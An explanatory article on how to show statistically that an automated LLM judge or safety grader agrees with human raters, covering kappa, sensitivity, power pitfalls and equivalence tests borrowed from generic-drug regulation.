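# Showing that an automated judge agrees with human raters: equivalence tests and acceptable margins

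## Automated judges, human raters and the statistics used to compare them

An automated judge is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that scores or labels the output of an AI system in place of a human rater. Researchers use such judges to rank chatbots, to clean training data and to count how often a model does something dangerous. Judges used for the last purpose are called safety graders, and they decide whether an output or an action is harmful, unsafe or against a rule. Anyone who replaces human raters with a model should provide some evidence that its labels are close enough to the ones people would have given. Deciding how close is close enough is partly a statistical question. Drug regulators face a similar question when a company wants to sell a generic version of an existing medicine, and they have strict rules for answering it. Evaluators of AI systems more often report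 an agreement score and leave readers to decide whether it is high enough.

### What judges and graders do

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design for an automated judge. The researchers gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a user's question and two chatbots' answers, and told it to explain briefly which answer was better and then give a verdict of A, B or tie. In one example, the user asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. One chatbot repeated a sentence about the money supply. The other described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 chose it, as nearly any reader would. In another example, the user asked for the total price of ten books, which was $280. The chatbots answered $115 and $295, and GPT-4 judged $295 correct, although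 it answered $280 when the researchers asked it the same question without the chatbots' answers.

A safety grader usually judges one text at a time. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), GPT-5.4 reads the record of a four-turn task and labels the whole episode safe or unsafe. Human annotators checked its labels by judging whether the agent had respected its stated authority and safety boundaries throughout. The framework's attack success rate, which a reader would use to compare agents, is calculated by tallying GPT-5.4's labels.

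Researchers have moved away from human raters mostly to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for 20 questions, about $35 an hour, which becomes expensive when every new model needs thousands of verdicts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that models label large datasets quickly, do not tire and avoid some of the ways people misread guidelines. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on language generation and found automated judges in less than 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. The share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. Papers with an automated judge were somewhat more likely than the rest to include human ratings as well, so one has not simply replaced the other. But only 16% of the 2025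 papers, about a third of those that used an automated judge, explicitly compared the judge with human raters.

### How researchers usually check a judge

To check an automated judge, researchers have people label a sample of items as the human reference, have the judge label the same items, and report how well the two sets of labels match. For *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, researchers compared Claude Opus 5.5's safety verdicts with manual ones on 300 randomly drawn transcripts. The verdicts matched on 269 of them, or 89.7%.

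Small choices in this procedure can change the result, such as whether the human raters see the judge's verdict before they settle on their own. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to raters who had disagreed with it, and in 34% of those cases the raters were willing to change their vote. Careful studies therefore hide the automated labels. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), two authors checked a GPT-4o-mini grader by labelling 200 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They looked at the grader's labels only after resolving their own disagreements.

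When several people rate each item, researchers commonly treat the median or mean rating as the right answer and report one coefficient for the whole benchmark. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, object that the right answer may not exist. They reanalysed 400 commit messages, programmers' notes explaining a change to their code, that six people had rated from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the messages, the six ratings spanned two points or more. A judge that misses the median on such a message may have given the same rating as one of the six people. This is why researchers are interested in comparing the judge's score with human-human agreement, the rate at which people agree with one another on the same items.

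### The claim of 2023

Zheng and colleagues' study became famous for comparing an automated judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model matches human preferences as well as people match each other's, and many later papers have relied on this result. The models are now long out of date, but the same form of argument is still used.

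The 85% and 81% agreement figures exclude ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. This also excludes every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, because the study counted those as ties. With ties included, first-turn agreement falls to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for people, where random voting would give 33%. On the second turn, the figure for people is slightly higher, at 67% compared with 66% for GPT-4.

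A judge can also beat the human-human agreement figure merely by voting with the majority, as Zheng and colleagues point out in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human-human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The same appendix compares both human raters and GPT-4 with the majority vote, ties included. On the first turn, human raters score 81% and GPT-4 67%, though each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. It is not obvious which comparison is fair. The study measured helpfulness, and Zheng and colleagues say that it largely neglects safety. Language models later failed a formal test for replacing human raters on the same data.

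### Measures of agreement

Kumar and colleagues checked their safety grader and reported totals and error counts. These give the four inner cells of a table small enough to work through by hand.

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Grader: harmless | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines percentage agreement as the number of matching labels divided by the number of items. Here it is (99 + 87) / 200, or 93%. The grader and humans differ on the other 14 items, which are called discordant.

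Some matches would occur by luck. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. Even if they never looked at the items, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of them, or 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

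Expected agreement is calculated from how often the humans and the grader use each label. In the table, the humans call 56% of the responses harmful and the grader calls 50% harmful, so chance alone would produce 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.50, or 50% agreement. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

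Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the rate at which two labels drawn at random from all raters' pooled labels would differ. Observed disagreement in the table is 7%, expected disagreement is just under 50%, and alpha is again 0.86. With two raters and two labels, the coefficients barely differ. Alpha is more useful in messier cases because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a one-point disagreement on a five-point scale as less serious than a three-point one. The correction for chance can be large. When Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed the MT-Bench votes, human raters matched the majority vote 83% of the time, but the alpha among them was only 0.48.

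Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the items carry the same label. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether edits to 100 test items had changed the intended feature. One answered yes every time and the other 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 98%, so kappa was zero. A milder case comes from *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, where a harm grader agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of responses but had a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. Neither figure seems wrong, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only one can be misled.

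Sensitivity and specificity separate missed harms from false alarms, which none of the measures above does. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that a grader flags, taking the human reference as the truth. In the table it is 99 of 112, or 88%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the grader leaves unflagged, here 87 of 88, or 99%. Kumar and colleagues' grader therefore made 13 misses and one false alarm, an imbalance that does not show up in its 93% agreement or its kappa of 0.86. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, a judge that marked answers correct or incorrect had the same agreement and kappa, but 22 of its 31 errors were too lenient and 9 were too strict.

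Even the 88% needs careful interpretation, because it depends on how the sample was drawn. To avoid a sample of mostly safe responses, Kumar and colleagues drew 100 that the grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. If the grader flags 100 of every 1,000 responses in ordinary use, and its error rate within each group stays the same, the 900 responses it clears would contain 117 harmful ones. It would have caught 99 of 216 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 46%, even though percentage agreement would be 88%. Kumar and colleagues describe their published rates of harm as mild underestimates, but on these assumptions the underestimate would be large, since a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of almost 22%. Misses may be rarer among the responses of a well-behaved model, however, and 200 labels are too few to settle the matter.

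### From a sample to a conclusion

Every figure so far comes from a sample and would vary from one sample to another. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals computed would contain the true value. For the 269 matches in 300 in *DailySafe*, the interval runs from roughly 86% to 93%. It accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for a biased human reference or a sample unlike the cases the grader will be used on.

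A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers assume for the sake of argument and then try to refute. In the most familiar tests, the claim is that there is no difference, for instance that the judge and the human raters flag the same share of responses. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far from it as the observed data. When the p-value falls below a threshold, by convention 0.05, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

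Power is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis when a real difference of a given size exists. It depends heavily on the number of items. If one grader is right 80% of the time and another 90%, a test with 30 items for each will usually fail to detect the difference, and a test with 3,000 items for each will almost never fail to detect it.

In two 2026 papers, researchers defend an automated judge with an argument already used in 2023 for older models, that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, the judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports kappas between the judge and experts that fall within the range of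 kappas between pairs of experts, and takes this to support using the judge at scale. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the judge agreed with annotators 78.1% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 80.0% of the time.

Judging whether these gaps are as small as they look requires a standard. Under the customary labels for kappa, 0.71 is "substantial" and 0.35 is "fair", but these labels don't account for the consequences of an error. Other judges' scores don't help much either. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies, but a level of agreement that is usual in medicine is not necessarily safe. Agreement also depends on the rating scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. Models and people agreed best on a scale of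 0 to 5 and worst on one of 0 to 10. Calderon and colleagues observe that the field has no established criterion for deciding from any of these measures whether a judge agrees with people.

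## Why finding no significant difference does not show agreement

In some of the studies above, a judge's agreement with people came within about two percentage points of people's agreement with each other. A p-value above 0.05 from a significance test on such a gap does not justify reporting that the judge and the human raters do not differ, or replacing the raters with the judge.

### The faulty step

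Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. Assume that the judge and the human raters pass the same share of items.
2. On that assumption, a gap at least as large as the observed one would not be unusual (p > 0.05).
3. Therefore, the judge and the human raters pass the same share of items.

A high p-value shows that the data are compatible with no difference between the judge and the human raters, but it doesn't show that they agree. The same data may also be compatible with a judge whose pass rate is three or ten percentage points lower than the raters', and a high p-value gives no reason to prefer zero to these differences. A significant result gives some reason to reject the assumption of no difference, because the data would be rare if it were true. But when the data would be common under that assumption, they give little reason to accept it if they would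 be about as common under the alternatives.

Finding no significant difference would show that the judge agrees with human raters if the test would almost certainly have detected any difference large enough to matter. In a small study, the test is usually not that sensitive.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. Usually, they wrote, "all that has been shown is an absence of evidence of a difference". One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that sample, they had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they had called clinically worthwhile, no higher than the test's false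 alarm rate when two treatments are identical. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

This mistake can also hide a treatment's benefit. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Because most of the trials had looked like failures, doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value.

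### The same judge with ten times the data

Suppose people and an automated judge each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as pass or fail. People pass 84 and the judge passes 78. They disagree on 16 answers, of which 11 are passed only by the people and 5 only by the judge.

The standard test for paired labels like these is McNemar's, which uses only the items on which the people and the judge disagree. If both had the same underlying pass rate, each of these items would be equally likely to be passed by the people alone or by the judge alone, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses split at least as unevenly as 11 to 5 about 21% of the time, so the p-value is 0.21 and the difference is not significant.

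A confidence interval for the gap is more informative. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another:

gap = (11 − 5) / 100 = 6 points

standard error = √(11 + 5 − (11 − 5)² / 100) / 100 = about 4 points

95% interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 4, or about −2 to 14 points

The judge might be slightly more lenient than the human raters, or it might fail 14 more answers in every hundred than they do. A report of "no significant difference" would leave out this range.

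Now suppose the researchers label 1,000 answers and every proportion stays the same. People pass 840, the judge passes 780, and the 160 discordant items split 110 to 50. The gap is still 6 points, but the interval now runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 points, and the p-value is a few in a million. The judge hasn't changed, and it agrees with people on 84% of the answers in both studies. If these proportions are the true ones, about three in four teams running a 100-item study will fail to detect the difference and could report that they found none between this judge and human raters.

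### Who gains from a weak study

Researchers who hope to find no difference have an incentive to collect less data or worse data, unlike those who hope to find one. Hauck and Anderson (1984) discuss a real case in *A New Statistical Procedure for Testing Equivalence in Two-Group Comparative Bioavailability Trials*. Two versions of a drug are bioequivalent if they reach the bloodstream at about the same rate and to about the same extent. Two researchers gave 18 people two forms of the antibiotic erythromycin. One form delivered only 79% as much of the drug as the other, but the p-value was 0.18, so the researchers declared the two forms bioequivalent.

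A common standard at the time allowed a difference of 20% in either direction, so even the observed average fell just outside it. When Hauck and Anderson tested the opposite hypothesis, that the two forms differed by 20% or more, they got a p-value of 0.80, which is no evidence against that hypothesis. They calculated that, with data this variable, a study would need 128 people to have an 80% chance of showing that two identical forms were equivalent. Such a study would have cost far more, and if the true figure was close to 79%, it would probably have overturned the conclusion.

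Careless labelling can have the same effect as a small sample. Suppose the raters in the 1,000-item study had been tired and had flipped one label in ten at random. On average, their passes would fall from 840 to 772, and the discordant items would split 110 to 118. The p-value would rise from a few in a million to about 0.6, so the difference would no longer be significant, even though agreement on individual items would drop from 84% to 77%. Most of the answers deserved a pass, so most of the random mistakes would turn passes into fails and bring the raters' number of passes closer to the stricter judge's. If the judge had been more lenient than the raters, the same mistakes would have widened the gap. Careless labelling doesn't always narrow the gap, but it generally adds discordant items, which widen the interval and make a given gap harder to detect.

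The choice of null hypothesis determines who has to provide the evidence. Under the usual null hypothesis of no difference, anyone who doubts the judge has to show that it differs from human raters, and a poor study counts in the judge's favour. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, doubt that many researchers know they can choose the null hypothesis. They point out that in public health and regulation, wrongly concluding that there is no difference is often the more serious error. The same concern applies to a safety grader, since people may stop checking outputs by hand once they believe the grader agrees with human raters.

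### Calculating power before the study

The most natural fix is to add the missing premise. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they would accept, and label enough items to have a high chance of detecting a gap that size. If the test then finds no significant difference, they conclude that the true gap is smaller than the margin. Hoenig and Heisey trace a version of this reasoning to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who held that researchers could accept the null hypothesis with a 10% risk of error if their study had 90% power.

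Planning is worth doing, if only because it prevents studies that are far too small. But Hoenig and Heisey object that the planned power is correct only if the researchers guessed the variability of the data correctly. They also object that Cohen's reasoning ignores the study's results. The 10% was fixed before anyone saw the labels, so it is the same whether the observed gap is zero or just short of significance.

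The judge example shows how this reasoning can go wrong. The margin here is 10 points, chosen only for illustration. If people and the judge disagree on about 16% of items, a study of 150 items has a better than 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. If the 24 discordant items in such a study split 16 to 8, the gap is 5.3 points and the p-value is 0.15, so this reasoning would accept the judge. But the 95% interval runs from −1 to almost 12 points, so the study has not ruled out a gap larger than the margin. The 1,000-item study did rule one out, since its interval ended at 8.5 points. But it also found a significant difference, so the same reasoning would reject the judge despite stronger evidence that the gap is within the margin.

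### Calculating power afterwards

Some researchers calculate power only after a test has failed to find a difference. They usually assume that the true difference equals the observed one and work out how often a study of the same size would detect it. The result is called observed power. They argue that if it is high, the test had a good chance of detecting a difference, so its failure to find one is evidence of agreement.

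Hoenig and Heisey show that observed power adds nothing, because the p-value already determines it. For a simple test the relation is approximately:

observed power = 1 − Φ(z needed for significance − z observed)

Here z is the difference divided by its standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A p-value of 0.21 corresponds to a z of 1.25, and significance at the 0.05 level requires 1.96. Observed power in the 100-item study is therefore 1 − Φ(0.71), or 24%, and it is the same in every study with a p-value of 0.21. A result exactly on the threshold has an observed power of 50%. In tests of this kind, a non-significant result therefore never has the high observed power that the argument requires.

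The reasoning also ranks studies backwards. Suppose a second judge is tested on 100 items and its 16 discordant items split 8 to 8. Its pass rate matches the human one exactly, and its observed power is 5%, the lowest possible. The judge with the 11 to 5 split has a 6-point gap and an observed power of 24%. Anyone who treats higher power as stronger support for "no difference" would have to say the evidence is better for the judge with the gap. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

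A more careful variant calculates the completed study's power to detect a difference that would matter in practice, rather than the observed difference. Hoenig and Heisey find the same paradox here. In one of their examples, the observed mean is 2, the result just misses significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data have not ruled out a true mean of 4, but someone using this reasoning would dismiss it because the test had a 97% chance of detecting it.

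Power calculated after a study still has some uses. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) defends it against blanket criticism, arguing that researchers treat power calculated in advance too generously and power calculated afterwards too harshly. BEBAC's *Post hoc Power*, a consultant's guide for people who run bioequivalence studies, says it may help a company design its next study after one has failed. But these uses are in planning or in assessing research methods, and they don't make a non-significant result evidence of agreement.

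### The power rule for generic drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once used a power rule to decide whether a generic drug matched the original. A generic passed if a test at the 0.05 level found no significant difference between the products' averages and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference of 20%. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* dates the rule to 1972 and says that no other country's regulator adopted it.

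The rule did stop companies from getting approval by running tiny studies. In BEBAC's worked example, a study of 12 people finds averages only about 3% apart but fails because its estimated power is 46%. The erythromycin study would have failed too, because its power to detect a 20% difference was at most about 20%, according to Hauck and Anderson's figures.

*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) examines which results pass the rule, using a margin of 20 units and a small study with an observed difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant, the estimated power is just high enough, and the drug passes, even though the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 23 units and extends beyond the margin. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant and the drug fails, even though the interval runs from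 about 6 to 14 units and lies entirely within the margin.

This happens because the rule requires the observed difference to be non-significant, which means smaller than about two standard errors. The standard error shrinks as a study improves, so a company that measured its drug more precisely had to show a smaller difference, even though the margin stayed the same. Schuirmann concluded that the rule's pattern of passes and failures was "simply not that of a sensible test".

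Schuirmann also calculated how often the rule would pass a drug whose true difference was exactly at the margin and which should therefore fail. This risk depended on the size and precision of the study, and its maximum was 6% with 12 people, almost 10% with about 40 and almost 12% with about 100. Many users thought the risk was 5% because they ran the test at the 0.05 level, and others thought it was 20% because they required 80% power, but both groups were wrong. In very precise studies the risk fell to nearly zero, but so did the chance of passing many drugs that should have passed. When the standard error was one eighth of the margin, the rule passed identical products 95% of the time, but it almost never passed a product whose true difference was 60% of the margin.

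The FDA gave up this approach. Its *Statistical Procedures for Bioequivalence Studies Using a Standard Two-Treatment Crossover Design* (1992) called standard methods based on the null hypothesis "not appropriate to assess bioequivalence". The agency instead used two one-sided tests, which assume that the products differ by too much and require the company to disprove that.

### When a significant difference is too small to matter

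The opposite mistake is to reject a judge just because a test finds a significant difference. Suppose a company has 100,000 answers with human labels, and the judge disagrees with the human label on 16,000 of them. It fails 8,250 answers that people passed and passes 7,750 that people failed, so its pass rate is half a percentage point lower than theirs. The p-value is below 0.0001, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.25 to 0.75 points. For most purposes this difference would be trivial. Almost no judge will have exactly the same pass rate as human raters, so a large enough sample will nearly always produce a significant difference.

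Whether a difference exists and whether it is small enough are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* makes this point about tests for difference and tests for equivalence. With the illustrative margin of 10 points, the combinations look like this:

| Items | Discordant split | Gap in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Gap of 10 points ruled out? |
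|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 to 5 | 6 (−2 to 14) | No | No |
| 100 | 14 to 2 | 12 (4.5 to 19.5) | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 80 to 80 | 0 (−2.5 to 2.5) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 110 to 50 | 6 (3.5 to 8.5) | Yes | Yes |

A significance test alone cannot distinguish between the two studies marked "No" in the fourth column, even though one is quite good evidence of similar pass rates and the other is nearly worthless.

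*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on measuring how confident language models are in their answers, argues that "we observed no effect" is not a valid way to claim that two measurement conditions agree. The study fixed a margin in advance and compared three pairs of conditions on 198 questions. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one of them, the interval excluded zero, which showed that the two conditions differed but not whether the difference was small enough to ignore.

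## How equivalence and non-inferiority tests work

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by making the null hypothesis that the judge and the human raters differ by at least the margin. If a study is too small to reject that hypothesis, the judge fails the test.

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which the FDA adopted. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to Westlake and to Schuirmann, who criticized the agency's earlier power rule. In *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, Lakens (2017) judges that more powerful tests add too little power to justify their complexity.

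### Two null hypotheses

Let the gap be the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate, and let Δ be the margin. The judge can be too far from people in two ways, and each has its own null hypothesis:

lower null hypothesis: gap ≤ −Δ (the judge is too lenient)

upper null hypothesis: gap ≥ Δ (the judge is too strict)

Each also has its own test statistic:

z lower = (observed gap + Δ) / standard error

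z upper = (observed gap − Δ) / standard error

At the 5% level, researchers reject the lower null hypothesis if z lower is above 1.645 and the upper one if z upper is below −1.645. The threshold is 1.645 and not the familiar 1.96 because each test looks in only one direction. When the same items have both human and judge labels, the standard error is:

standard error = √((SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂) / n)

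SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the human and judge labels, r is the correlation between them, and n is the number of items. For pass/fail labels, the formula gives the same result as the calculation from discordant items in the previous section.

In that section's 1,000-item study, people passed 84% of the answers and the judge passed 78%, and the standard error of the difference was 1.25 points. If people and the judge had labelled separate sets of 1,000 answers, the term containing r would disappear and the standard error would rise to 1.75 points. Getting it back down to 1.25 would take about twice as many answers in each set, which is a good reason to have people and the judge label the same answers.

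With a margin of 10 points, z lower is 12.8 and z upper is −3.2. Both pass their thresholds, so the study shows equivalence. With a margin of 5 points, z lower passes at 8.8 but z upper fails at +0.8, so the study doesn't show equivalence. The data rule out a judge that is 5 points too lenient, but not one that is 5 points too strict. Because both null hypotheses must be rejected, researchers report only the larger of the two p-values, which is 0.0007 for the 10-point margin and 0.79 for the 5-point margin.

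TOST needs no correction for running two tests, because it declares equivalence only if both succeed. A stricter threshold is often needed when a lucky success on either test would be enough. Suppose the margin is 10 points and the judge's true pass rate is exactly 10 points below people's. The null hypothesis that the judge is at least 10 points below is then true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is 5%. TOST must also reject the other null hypothesis, that the judge is at least 10 points above, and this can only reduce the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence. The true gap can't lie at both ends of the margin at once, so that chance is at most 5%, and it is smaller if the true gap lies beyond the margin.

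### The interval rule

The same test can be done with a confidence interval. Rejecting both null hypotheses means that:

observed gap + 1.645 × standard error < Δ

observed gap − 1.645 × standard error > −Δ

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so TOST at the 5% level shows equivalence exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margin. More generally, a test at level α corresponds to a 100(1 − 2α)% interval, as *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* explains. In the 1,000-item study, the 90% interval runs from about 3.9 to 8.1 points. It lies inside a 10-point margin but not a 5-point one, and it excludes zero regardless of the margin.

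Many people find a 90% interval lenient, since nearly all other studies report a 95% one. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority, describes 90% intervals as typical of equivalence trials, but the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires 95% intervals for both kinds of comparison. A company claiming that its drug is better than another must usually show that a 95% interval lies entirely above zero, which leaves a 2.5% risk of making the claim falsely. Using the same interval for equivalence and non-inferiority keeps that risk at 2.5%. The guideline does not cover bioequivalence studies of generic drugs.

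Statisticians have argued about which confidence interval to use. *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* reports the objection that the wider interval halves the intended error rate and reduces a study's power by roughly 10%. Both rules are valid, but they carry different risks, so a report should state which one it used.

The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval would rarely matter in the 1,000-item study, where the 90% interval ends at 8.1 points and the 95% interval at 8.5. It matters more in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which compares ratings of a small model's audio adjustments with ratings of GPT-4o mini's. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale, inside the margin of 0.25, so the researchers reported equivalence. A 95% interval would run from about −0.02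 to 0.25, with its upper end almost exactly on the margin.

### Different, equivalent, both or neither

Lakens sorts results into the four combinations from the previous section by using a 95% interval to test for a difference and a 90% interval to test for equivalence. The table applies this rule to judges that disagree with people on 16% of items, with a stricter margin of 5 points.

| Items | Discordant split | Gap in points (90% interval) | Different? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
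|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 to 80 | 0 (−2.1 to 2.1) | No | Yes | Any gap is smaller than the margin |
| 1,000 | 94 to 66 | 2.8 (0.7 to 4.9) | Yes | Yes | The judge is stricter, but by an acceptable amount |
| 1,000 | 110 to 50 | 6 (3.9 to 8.1) | Yes | No | The judge is stricter, perhaps by too much |
| 100 | 8 to 8 | 0 (−6.6 to 6.6) | No | No | Collect more labels |

The judge in the last row has the same observed pass rate as people and still fails, because 100 items are too few to rule out a gap of 5 points. Failing the test doesn't prove that a judge is unacceptable. Even in the third row, the interval includes gaps of 4 to 5 points, which are within the margin. We could conclude that the gap is too large only if the whole interval lay beyond 5 points.

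Passing the test supports a conclusion only about the quantity tested. For example, the judge in the first row matches the human raters' pass rate but disagrees with them on 160 answers.

### How many items a test needs

The interval rule also shows how many items to label. If the true gap is zero, the observed gap will vary around zero with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. The judge passes when the observed gap is closer to zero than Δ − 1.645 × standard error, so:

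power = 2 × Φ(Δ / standard error − 1.645) − 1

For 80% power, Φ must equal 0.90, and the expression in brackets must equal 1.282. The margin must therefore be 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.927, standard errors wide. With paired pass/fail labels and no true gap, the standard error is √(D / n), where D is the share of items that are discordant. This gives:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × D / Δ²

If D is 0.16, a margin of 5 points requires 8.57 × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 550 items. A margin of 10 points requires about 140, and a margin of 2 points about 3,400. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. Using a 95% interval instead of a 90% one raises each number by about 23%.

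These numbers apply to a judge whose pass rate exactly matches that of human raters. Few judges match exactly, so a study planned for a gap of zero can easily be inconclusive. If the true gap is 2 percentage points and the margin is 5, the gap is only 3 points below the margin. A study of 550 items would then have about a 54% chance of showing equivalence, and 80% power would take about 1,100 items.

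Some studies cannot succeed, whatever the observed gap. With 170 items, 16% of them discordant, the 90% interval extends more than 5 points to each side of the observed gap. Even if the discordant items split 50:50, the study would fail a 5-point margin, and the researchers would know this before collecting any labels.

### When worse is possible in only one direction

A non-inferiority test tests only one of the two null hypotheses, that the new method is worse than the old one by at least the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power. In the sample-size formula, 0.842 replaces 1.282, so a 5-point margin requires about 400 items instead of 550.

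A non-inferiority test only makes sense if a difference in one direction is worse than in the other. If researchers use a judge to estimate how often a chatbot gives acceptable answers, a judge that passes too many is as misleading as one that passes too few, so they need an equivalence test. They can still set unequal limits. For example, the judge in the 1,000-item study would pass a test that allowed it to be up to 10 points stricter than people but only 2 points more lenient.

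Higher agreement is better than lower agreement, so Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use a non-inferiority test for it in *AltRA-Test*. They take three human labels for each item, replace one with the judge's, and check that agreement among the three doesn't fall by more than a margin. They argue that an equivalence test could reject a judge for raising agreement, even if the judge reflected the raters' shared view more reliably than a typical person would. In their main experiment, 71 combinations of judge and dataset passed, and the judge raised agreement in 49 of them.

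Higher agreement isn't always desirable, though. Some researchers collect several labels to learn how people's opinions differ, and a judge that made the labels more uniform would hide those differences. For these cases, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of their test. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also tests for equivalence when a model replaces one of the human annotators.

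A safety grader needs two non-inferiority tests, one on sensitivity and one on specificity, each with its own margin. Non-inferiority is the right test for sensitivity because a grader that catches more harmful outputs than human raters do is acceptable. The specificity test is needed because a grader that flagged everything would easily pass the sensitivity test. If the grader must pass both, neither test needs a stricter significance threshold, for the same reason that the two tests in TOST don't.

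The term "non-inferior" can mislead. Suppose a grader's sensitivity is 3 points below that of human raters, with a 95% interval from 1 to 5 points below. With a margin of 6 points, the grader is non-inferior even though the same data show that it is worse.

### Repeated ratings and related items

The formulas so far treat every item as independent, but many test sets contain several answers to the same question or several turns of the same conversation. Suppose the 1,000 answers came from 200 questions with five answers each. If the judge is too strict on one answer to a question, it may well be too strict on the other four. Related items increase the variance of the gap by a factor of roughly:

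1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 560 independent ones. The 90% interval widens from 3.9–8.1 points to 3.2–8.8. Researchers who ignore the grouping get an interval that is too narrow and may declare equivalence without enough evidence.

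Repeated ratings cause a similar problem. If three people each rate the same 250 answers, they produce 750 ratings of only 250 answers. The simplest remedy is to average the ratings of each answer and test the 250 averages.

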